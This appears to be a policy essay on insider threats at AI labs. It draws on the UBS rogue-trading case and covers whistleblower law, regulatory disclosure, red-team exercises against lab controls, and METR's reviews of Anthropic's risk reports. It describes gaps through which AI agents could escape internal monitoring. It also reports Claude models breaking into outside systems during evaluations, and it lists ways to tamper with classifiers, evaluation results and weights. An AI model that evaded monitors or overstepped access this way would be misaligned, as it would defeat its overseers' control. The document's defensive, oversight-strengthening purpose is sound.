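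Hughes said he first felt "a bit sick", according to the Financial Conduct Authority's April 2014 notice banning him from the industry. The next day he asked how much the Umbrella was worth. By 7 February he supported it, and later that month he began suggesting how to split a day's profits between the Umbrella and the official results. In April he asked for some of the money to cover a loss of his own. He later admitted he had been "lying every day" to his managers.

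Hughes believed the Umbrella contained real profits, and the regulator did not find that he knew about the unauthorized trading that cost UBS $2.3 billion. But it concluded that his silence prevented the bank from identifying that trading. Anyone who investigated the Umbrella would have had to ask where the money came from.

He kept quiet partly because the desk had lost a lot of money the year before and the Umbrella protected it against further losses. He also expected that he and Adoboli would both lose their jobs if the bank found out, and he admitted that he stayed silent partly because he was complicit. A team at an AI lab could end up in the same position if a colleague's quiet change to a test helped it meet a deadline.

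On 20 January, Hughes had done nothing wrong, and he would have lost little more than a colleague's friendship by reporting. By April, he would have had to confess to his own wrongdoing. A lab can make it easier to report late by promising not to punish anyone for staying silent if they report within, say, two weeks of learning about a problem. After that, it could still treat people more leniently if they came forward before anyone asked, unless they had started the scheme.

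In the FCA's *Former UBS trader banned for failings*, the regulator's head of enforcement said that people in regulated jobs must blow the whistle on others. This duty gives a reluctant colleague an excuse for reporting a friend. But anyone who hesitates breaches it, so it works better with a grace period.

### How often tips expose fraud

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for investigators, regularly surveys its members about frauds people commit against their own employers. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Tips first revealed 43% of these frauds, internal audit 15% and management review 13%. Each of the other methods, including automated transaction monitoring, accounted for 5% or less.

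Employees provided 55% of the tips, so their tips revealed roughly 24% of the frauds (0.43 × 0.55), more than internal audit did. Many of the other tips came from customers and suppliers, who may notice a false invoice or missing goods. An AI lab can expect fewer tips from outsiders, because they are less likely to notice when an engineer loosens a classifier.

Tips usually come later than alerts from good monitoring. Frauds detected through a tip had lasted a median of 12 months, compared with 7 months for those detected by automated monitoring. Frauds by owners and executives lasted a median of 23 months, compared with 8 for those by ordinary employees. Executives may have better ways to hide a fraud, or their staff may be more afraid to report one.

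Organizations with a hotline or another formal reporting channel found frauds after a median of 11 months and lost $100,000, compared with 17 months and $150,000 for those without one. The channels may explain part of the difference, but organizations that set them up probably have better controls in general.

The survey includes only discovered frauds where the investigator was reasonably sure who was responsible. Each member described the largest case they had investigated in the period. The 43% is therefore the share of discovered frauds that tips revealed, not the chance that a tip will reveal a fraud. If an equal number of frauds remained hidden, tips would have revealed only 21.5% of the total.

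### Who may report what

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) forbids AI labs to punish certain employees for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager above them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate.

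A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research group LawAI, criticizes this threshold because employees can seldom calculate how much harm a new risk might cause. Someone who discovers that a classifier has been loosened would have to judge whether the change could contribute to harm on that scale.

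It may be easier to report a breach of the law. California already protects all employees who report a breach to a government agency or to a manager, and large labs now break the law if they don't follow their own published safety frameworks. If a framework promises that the people who approve a release will see every dangerous-capability result, an employee who learns that someone has hidden a result can report the broken promise without estimating casualties. But staff at a lab with a vague framework have less to report.

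SB 53 helps employees prove retaliation. Once an employee shows that their report contributed to a punishment such as dismissal, the lab must provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. The state's fine for retaliation is only $10,000, as LawAI points out, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53. The threat of a lawsuit by the employee may be a stronger deterrent.

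Legislators removed contractors from the bill's protections before it passed, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Outside evaluators have no protection either. Labs often hire contractors to attack and test models, so the law leaves out some of the people most likely to notice a weakened safeguard.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version dropped the original bill's whistleblower protections. But New York's general whistleblower law is broader than California's, because it covers contractors and protects people who warn of a danger to public health or safety even if nobody has broken a law.

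No federal law specifically protects AI lab staff. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, favour a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. It would protect warnings about a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, safety or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026) announced a separate bill in October for workers at companies that the Federal Trade Commission oversees. None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026.

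| Law | In force? | Whom it protects | What they may report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | A catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53 |
| California's general law | Yes | All employees | A breach of any law, including SB 53 |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Nobody | Not applicable |
| New York's general law | Yes | Employees and contractors | A breach of law or a danger to public health or safety |
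| EU whistleblower directive | Yes | Workers, contractors and their relatives | A breach of the EU's AI Act |
| US defence bill amendment | Proposed | Employees and contractors | A breach of law or a substantial and specific danger |

### What labs must tell regulators about internal use

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large labs, those with annual revenue of more than $500 million, to send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The summaries are due every three months by default, but California lets a lab choose another reasonable schedule, and New York can agree to a different one (DWT, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The public cannot see these summaries in either state.

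Labs must also describe in their frameworks how they manage risks from internal use. California specifically requires them to explain how they stop insiders from altering or taking the weights of unreleased models. A lab has to write a plan and follow it, but Delaney and colleagues note that neither state sets a minimum standard for the plan.

California requires labs to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and New York within 72 hours. In both states, secretly altering or stealing a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. A lab that discovered an employee had copied its best model would therefore not have to report the theft under this part of either law if nobody had yet been hurt.

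The EU's Code of Practice goes further on insiders. Companies that sign it must protect against insider threats, including sabotage by models, and describe all their security measures to the European AI Office. They must also explain how they use each model, including any part it plays in building or checking other models.

None of this gives independent testers a right to examine a model. California and New York both dropped plans for compulsory outside audits. A lab must disclose how much outside evaluators contributed to its risk assessments, but it doesn't have to involve any. In July 2026, House members introduced a bill that would bring in audits (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

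### The labs' own channels

SB 53 requires large labs to give covered employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally. The lab must update the employee who made the report every month on its investigation, and must share reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, the lab does not have to show it to that person.

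Some labs have made their own promises to staff who report concerns. The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy let staff report breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer and take complaints about that officer to the board. Microsoft's framework offers anonymity and protection from retaliation to employees who report concerns through the company's ordinary channels. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework refers employees to a separate, published policy on raising concerns. None of the three frameworks explicitly extends these promises to outside testers.

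Employees also need to know what they can say after they leave. In 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements, which forbade them to criticize the company. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused, although this put nearly $2 million of his vested shares at risk. Sayidali and colleagues recount that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Anthropic's 2025 policy promised not to use such agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns, and it let people who had signed one disclose that it existed.

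Retaliation is hard to prove even when an employee has signed nothing. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that the decision was unrelated to her objections. She denies the discrimination, and outsiders can't tell who is right.

A lab could reduce such doubts by requiring a board committee to approve the dismissal of anyone who has reported a safety concern in the past year. The committee would review the evidence for the stated reason and compare the penalty with past penalties for similar conduct. This would protect employees from retaliation and help an honest company show that it had a good reason for the dismissal.

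### What to keep confidential

The confidential annex that Delaney and colleagues propose would cover all of a lab's insider defences, separately from its reports on model behaviour. They compare it to the results of penetration tests (simulated break-ins), which companies rarely publish. They also warn that a misbehaving model might read whatever a lab discloses.

Employees already know many of these details, so the secrecy is more useful against outsiders who want to recruit or threaten one of them. For example, a foreign intelligence service would want to know who can copy the weights and when they work.

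But secrecy can also hide a weak or missing control. METR, which saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, concluded in October 2026 that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Barings kept its auditors' warning about Nick Leeson to itself, and the managers who read it left him in charge of both the front and back offices. With a confidential annex, somebody outside the bank would at least have seen the warning.

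That person would also have needed the power to act. LawAI notes that California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the summaries of internal-use risk, has no clear power to make a lab change anything. Delaney and colleagues accept that their proposal depends on whether regulators can assess what they receive. They want labs to include the strongest arguments against their own conclusions and to explain any evidence they leave out. This would help a regulator with few experts know what to ask.

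One way to decide what belongs in the annex is to ask whether a control would still work if every employee knew about it. A rule that two people must approve access to the weights would still work, so a lab can publish it. The exact pattern of downloads that triggers an alert should stay in the annex. The regulator should worry if most of a lab's controls depend on secrecy, because employees will eventually learn how they work.

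Labs could also publish how many internal safety reports they received in a year, how many they upheld and how long they took to handle them. Starting in January 2027, SB 53 requires the Attorney General to publish anonymized information about the reports the state receives, but it doesn't require labs to publish anything about internal reports. If a lab with 5,000 employees received no reports, it might have no problems, or its staff might not trust the reporting channel.

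### An altered test result

Suppose the invented lab is in California and has enough revenue for all of SB 53 to apply. An evaluator there tests a new model on 100 dangerous tasks, and it completes 31, above the 25% at which the lab requires stronger protections. Three days before the meeting to approve the release, the evaluator sees that the summary for executives gives the result as 22 out of 91, or 24%. Someone excluded nine tasks as faulty, all of which the model had completed. The two people who approved the change both report to the executive who wants to release the model.

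If the faults in the nine excluded tasks had nothing to do with whether the model passed, the chance that it passed all nine would be about one in 94,000. But the change might still be innocent. The lab should exclude any task with a shortcut that lets a model pass without a dangerous skill, and the model will probably have passed such a task. The evaluator therefore has good reason to ask questions but no proof of wrongdoing.

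| Route | What it could achieve | Where it could stop |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator's manager | A review of the nine tasks that day | The manager approved the change or is afraid to challenge it |
| The anonymous channel | An internal investigation | The release happens before the investigation ends |
| The board | A halt to the release | Directors see the report only in the next quarterly summary |
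| The Attorney General | An investigation and a penalty | The lab's framework is too vague for anyone to show a breach |
| A federal authority | Pressure from the government | No agency has clear responsibility |
| The press | Public pressure | SB 53 does not protect the evaluator |

The evaluator would probably tell the manager first. In the ACFE's survey, people who told somebody at work about a fraud, instead of using a formal channel, most often told their direct supervisor. This is the quickest route if the manager is honest and willing to contradict an executive.

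The anonymous channel is less anonymous than it seems, because the lab has only five evaluators and perhaps two of them worked on this test. It is also slow, and the first update may take a month. If directors receive reports once a quarter, a report that arrives on a random day takes about six weeks on average to reach them.

SB 53 would probably protect the evaluator for reporting to the Attorney General, because assessing dangerous capabilities is part of the evaluator's job. The evaluator would need reasonable cause to believe either that the release posed a catastrophic danger or that the lab had broken the law. The lab may not have published anything misleading before the release, so a claim that it had broken the law would depend on what its framework promised. Even if the Attorney General took the case seriously, an investigation would be unlikely to finish in three days.

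An evaluator from an outside testing company would be in a worse position. SB 53 wouldn't protect the evaluator or the company, which might lose its contract and future work from other labs. The company's managers could also stop the report before it reached the lab.

All these routes would be more useful if a report could delay the release. The lab could let any evaluator, including an outside one, attach a written doubt to a test result. Everyone who votes on the release would see it, and they couldn't vote until someone who reports to neither the product team nor the evaluators had examined the original result and the nine tasks. The system would save both versions automatically, so the evaluator wouldn't have to copy confidential files to prove what had changed.

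An evaluator could abuse this power to delay a release for weeks, so the lab could limit each delay to five working days, which is plenty of time to check nine tasks. If the doubt remained and the executives still wanted to release the model, they would first have to send the board their reasons. Contracts with outside testers should give them the same right, let them report concerns to the board and the Attorney General, and guarantee payment regardless of what they find.

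## Test the controls by trying to get round them

An approval rule or a reporting channel can look sound on paper and fail the first time somebody tries to get round it. The Swiss bank UBS reviewed its defences against rogue traders in 2008 and 2010, and was broadly satisfied both times. In 2011, Kweku Adoboli, a trader in its London branch, lost $2.3 billion. The official account is the *Final Notice* (2012) from the Financial Services Authority, then the UK's financial regulator.

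### Two reassuring reviews

After a trader's unauthorized trades caused Société Générale's loss in January 2008, UBS asked whether one of its own traders could do the same. That July, its operational risk department accepted that no bank could prevent all unauthorized trading, but it found no weakness that someone could exploit systematically over an extended period. It listed some lesser weaknesses and suggested a separate review of the exchange-traded funds (ETF) business because it was more complex. UBS gave the findings to the Financial Services Authority, which was satisfied with the bank's plans.

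In December 2010, the department went back over its concerns and judged that UBS had dealt with them.

| Concern in July 2008 | Judgement in December 2010 | What happened in summer 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on cancelled and amended trades did not reveal abnormal trading | New software sent supervisors reports and alerts | The desk's current supervisor did not receive these reports |
| Supervisors lacked useful information | The software had improved supervision | Nobody asked why the desk's revenue had soared |
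| Control staff did not challenge traders enough | Communication and training had fixed this | Junior staff accepted Adoboli's explanations |
| The ETF business might need its own review | A recent audit had covered the desk, so it did not | The ETF desk lost $2.3 billion |

By then Adoboli had been hiding unauthorized trades for two years. An independent investigation, which the British and Swiss regulators asked UBS to commission, traced his methods to December 2008, five months after the first review. The amounts were much smaller until 2011.

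UBS's internal auditors had come close to identifying the problem in June 2010. They found that the bank did not ensure supervisors always received the reports they needed, and that compliance staff did not monitor how supervisors handled irregular alerts. But the auditors graded these findings as medium risk, so the board's risk and audit committees did not hear about them. The grade also allowed auditors to close a finding by reviewing documents, without testing whether the remedy worked. They were eventually satisfied that UBS had resolved all the findings.

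### How Adoboli hid his positions

Most of the losses came from futures on share indices. In spring 2011, UBS set the desk's limits on net exposure at $50 million overnight and $100 million during the day. Adoboli disguised much larger positions by offsetting them with trades that had no counterparty.

A futures trade between two UBS desks should appear in the bank's records twice, as one desk's purchase and the other's sale. But the front office risk system let Adoboli enter the other party simply as "internal" and did not require a matching entry, so he could offset a real purchase with a fictitious sale.

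He also entered genuine futures trades into the risk system late, after the settlement system already had them. Until he did, he could manipulate the profit or loss that the risk system showed.

His false ETF trades had no outside party either. He gave some of them deferred settlement dates, so nobody would expect money or shares to change hands until later. He entered others at prices far from the market's, and no automatic filter flagged such prices or unusually large trades. When he changed an ETF price in the risk system, the old price remained in the system that recorded the trade, so comparing the two systems would have exposed the change.

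### Reports that reached the wrong people

In April 2011, the desk moved to a new division. Its previous supervisor had sat close to the traders in London, while the new one worked in the United States. The bank's supervision software kept sending the report on cancelled, amended and late ETF trades to the previous supervisor, who was no longer responsible for the desk. The equivalent report for futures did not work until 26 August 2011, and after that it went only to the traders.

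Other signs did reach the managers. The desk earned $9 million in all of 2010 and $52 million in the second quarter of 2011. Its managers had expected some increase because they had raised its limits, but revenue rose several times faster than the limits did. Between 23 June and 15 July, the desk exceeded its limits four times. One of those times, the supervisor congratulated the traders on the day's profit, though he also reminded them to ask permission first.

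Staff in the operations division saw their job as helping traders clear discrepancies quickly. Some in the middle office hoped to become traders. The ETF desk had always produced many discrepancies, so junior staff expected them and did not investigate.

The reconciliations still found some of the false internal trades. One stayed on the daily list of exceptions from mid-July until Adoboli reversed it in August, and a junior employee accepted his explanation. On 19 August, the supervisor learned of other internal futures with only one side. Adoboli said he had been too busy to enter some new ETF trades and had used the futures as placeholders. His managers told him in writing that this was unacceptable but did not properly investigate whether his explanation was true.

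The finance division could suspend a profit or loss, keeping it out of the desk's results while somebody corrected an apparent booking error. In August, Adoboli requested suspensions worth $1.6 billion, about 30 times the desk's revenue for the previous quarter. The junior controller who handled them did not adequately challenge him or alert anyone more senior.

A month-end check also found a discrepancy of 209 million Swiss francs. A risk committee discussed it in late August and concluded that no money was at risk. Adoboli cleared it on 31 August, and UBS discovered the losses two weeks later.

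In July 2011, the auditors raised a significant concern that nobody had decided who should check whether the supervision software received complete data. They gave managers until 31 December to deal with it.

A court convicted Adoboli of two counts of fraud, acquitted him of four counts of false accounting and sentenced him to seven years in prison. The Financial Services Authority fined UBS £29.7 million.

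### Whether a control exists, runs and catches someone who knows it

UBS's reviews mostly established that controls existed, which a reviewer can do by reading a policy or looking at the software. To learn whether a control runs, someone has to trigger it. A supervisor who asked a colleague to enter and cancel one small futures trade in June 2011 would have found, perhaps within an afternoon, that no report arrived.

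A control can also run and still miss an insider who understands it. The reconciliations at UBS ran all summer, but anyone who had dealt with the operations staff for long would have known that the staff usually accepted a technical explanation for a discrepancy. To find this weakness, a tester would have had to give them a false explanation and see whether anyone checked it. Cancelling a trade and waiting for the report would not have revealed it.

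Test results also go out of date. A test in December 2010 might have shown the ETF report reaching the right supervisor, because the desk had not yet moved. So a lab needs to repeat its tests after a reorganization or software change, as well as on a regular schedule.

AI labs have had controls that existed but did not run, such as Anthropic's biology classifiers during the eleven-month gap that ai.rud.is describes. At OpenAI, METR tested whether AI agents could in principle escape the company's internal monitoring. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that METR found several new vulnerabilities and estimated that only about 75% to 94% of the traffic from OpenAI's more powerful internal agents was eligible for monitoring. OpenAI has since said that it patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. METR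 has not evaluated that claim, so outsiders still have only the company's word for the repair, much as the evidence for some of UBS's repairs came from documents.

### An exercise with authorized insiders

METR's test was about agents. A lab can test the controls that apply to its staff by authorizing a few employees to attempt harmless changes to its safeguards and recording whether anybody catches the attempts. No major lab appears to have published the results of such an exercise.

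For the invented lab of 50 people, the attempts might look like this.

| Safeguard | Harmless attempt | Who should catch it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Add an unapproved line asking for shorter sentences | Safeguards engineers |
| Classifier threshold | Loosen it for one test account that no customer uses | Evaluators |
| Exemption list | Add an invented customer that sends no requests | Evaluators |
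| Safety-training data | Add 20 harmless examples after the review, and remove them before the run | Safeguards engineers |
| Evaluation results | Change one figure in the results for a retired model | Safeguards engineers |
| Logs | Stop recording from a machine that does no real work | Evaluators |

The testers should be people who do these jobs every day, because an outsider's failure to get past a control shows little about whether an insider could. If a colleague asks about the change, the tester gives a plausible explanation agreed in advance with the organizers. The attempt counts as caught only if the colleague looks for evidence from someone else or keeps the alert open. At UBS, the operations division would have scored well on a test that counted every question to the trader as a success.

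Apart from the tester, perhaps three people should know about an attempt: the chair of the board's safety committee, someone from an outside body, and an engineer who can undo the change. None of them should manage the people under test. The outside body should receive a written plan before each attempt. Otherwise, an employee caught weakening a safeguard could claim it was a test, and a friendly executive could confirm it. Afterwards, the outside body should compare the plan with the logs to check that the tester changed nothing else.

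For each attempt, the lab should record whether anyone caught it, who did, how long it took and which control alerted them. It should set a deadline for detection in advance and count anything caught later as a miss, such as a loosened classifier that nobody notices for three weeks. If 30 attempts are all caught eventually but only 24 are caught within the deadline, the lab has missed 20% of them.

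In some attempts, a senior person should pressure staff to bypass a control. With the board's permission, an executive could tell an approver to skip a review because a customer is waiting. The approver passes by refusing or by reporting the instruction. This is probably the most uncomfortable test, but a lab that leaves it out won't learn whether its controls can stop management override.

If an attempt succeeds, the lab should keep the finding open, even after documenting the repair, until a different tester has repeated the attempt and somebody has caught it.

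### What 30 attempts can show

Suppose the lab makes 30 attempts and its staff catch them all. If the controls really miss a share *p* of such attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others, the chance of a perfect score is (1 − *p*)³⁰. Setting this at 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still consistent with the result at 95% confidence:

(1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 9.5%

If staff catch all 30 test attempts, the true miss rate could still be almost 10%, using a 95% upper confidence bound. When there are no misses, dividing three by the number of attempts gives roughly the same bound. The lab would need 59 attempts without a miss to lower the bound to 5%, and 299 to lower it to 1%. If staff missed one attempt out of 30, the bound would rise to about 15%.

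These figures apply only to the kinds of attempt the lab tried. Thirty attempts to tamper with the system prompt don't show whether the controls would catch tampering with the training data. If the lab divides its 30 attempts equally among its six safeguards, each safeguard gets five, and catching all five is still consistent with a miss rate of up to 45%.

An average miss rate can also mislead. Suppose the lab always catches changes to five of its safeguards and never catches changes to the sixth. Its average miss rate is 17%, but an insider who knows about the sixth will succeed every time. After a first round of tests that covers every safeguard, the lab should concentrate on those where it missed the most changes. It should also let testers propose their own attempts, since the people who designed a control are unlikely to think of everything it misses.

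The lab can rarely prove that a miss rate is very low, because it can't run hundreds of realistic tests a year on 50 people. Tests are much better at finding faults. If a control misses 10% of attempts, 30 attempts have a 96% chance of revealing at least one miss (1 − 0.9³⁰). If the control isn't running at all, as with UBS's futures report, the first attempt will reveal it.

### Trust, accidents and advance warning

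Some employees will resent colleagues who lie to them on the company's orders, and a badly run programme could make people reluctant to help one another. The lab should use volunteers as testers, and tell everyone that exercises take place and what testers may and may not do. It should report results for each control and never punish anyone for failing to spot a test, since a reviewer who fears punishment may hide a real mistake.

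Staff may also start to assume that every anomaly is a test. In the earlier example, comparing the lab's records produced three alerts a week, or about 150 a year. Adding thirty tests a year would make about one alert in six a test, which seems low enough that staff would keep taking alerts seriously. Staff should treat every alert as real until the organizers tell them it was a test, and the organizers should do so only after staff have finished their checks.

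Tests can cause real harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organizations' systems during evaluations. The models ran without the cyber safeguards of the released versions, which is normal for such tests. The tests relied on isolation, and Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to it.

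The safety measures for an insider exercise should be checked just as carefully. Someone other than the tester should confirm that the test account has no customers and that the invented customer can't send requests. Every change should expire automatically, in case the engineer responsible for undoing it is unavailable. Some safeguards are too dangerous to weaken even briefly. For example, testers should check the protection of the weights by trying to copy a file of random numbers with a similar name and size, not the weights themselves.

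Managers who find out when a test is coming can make their teams look better than they are. Suppose reviewers catch 95% of bad changes in a week when they expect a test and 60% in any other week. If their manager warns them before every test, the lab will record a 95% catch rate, but a bad change made by an insider who avoids those weeks has only a 60% chance of being caught. The outside body should choose the dates at random. It can also compare how fast reviewers handled ordinary requests on test days and on other days, because a clear difference would suggest that someone had warned them.

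### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Outside reviewers usually have to rely on a lab's description of its controls. The clearest example is METR's review of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026). The report concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, whereas Anthropic's previous report had called it very low.

Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can conceal, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that its monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm a misaligned model might attempt. It also argues that the risk from misalignment someone has deliberately engineered is low.

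Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave a best guess that the overall risk was indeed low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They placed less weight on the safeguards and alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version added to their doubts about its monitoring.

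The agreement is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. Limited capabilities are a good reason to be calm about today's models, but that reason won't hold as models improve, which is happening quickly. It also doesn't apply to employees. An engineer with permission to loosen a classifier can already do so, so the quality of the controls matters now.

Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could judge whether the evidence in it supported the conclusion, but they did not try to get past the controls. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. Its feedback led to small changes in wording and clarity, and some in method, but did not alter any conclusion. Anthropic does not appear to have published a separate reply.

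### What outside reviewers can inspect

Access varies between reviews. For its March 2026 review of the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received an unredacted report, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Outside criticism can also have some effect. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR judged that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion, and at the time expected Anthropic to revise the public version (METR, 2026).

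On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff almost the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, along with company hardware and desks. Akinai (2026), writing for a Japanese news site, reported that Anthropic would have no veto over publication of their risk analysis. Jurkovic and colleagues had begun their review under the older terms, without this access.

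Giving evaluators more access does not guarantee that the public learns more. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely state their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still disclose the redactions, and it listed the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, relied far less on evidence that readers could not see.

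The redactions matter because METR disagreed with part of Anthropic's assessment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but called it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. When a committee of the UK House of Commons asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to supply the unredacted report. In the letter, dated 4 December, White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

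Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, argued in September that verification is premature because labs' safety claims are too imprecise to prove or disprove. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) calls for outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Readers could then judge the investigators too, and a lab would find it harder to benefit from choosing friendly ones.

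Even a reviewer with an employee's access can't inspect records that the lab never made or has overlooked. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases where models had reached the internet during cyber tests, and found three incidents. It found a fourth only because, while assembling transcripts for METR, it noticed a set that the search had missed. The outside request was therefore useful before METR had read any transcripts. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

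A lab should limit and log the access of evaluators who work inside it, and include them in its exercises. These evaluators are also well placed to help run the exercises by holding the sealed plans, choosing the dates and publishing how many attempts of each kind they made, how many the staff caught and how quickly. A lab could redact how each attempt worked and still let them publish those figures.
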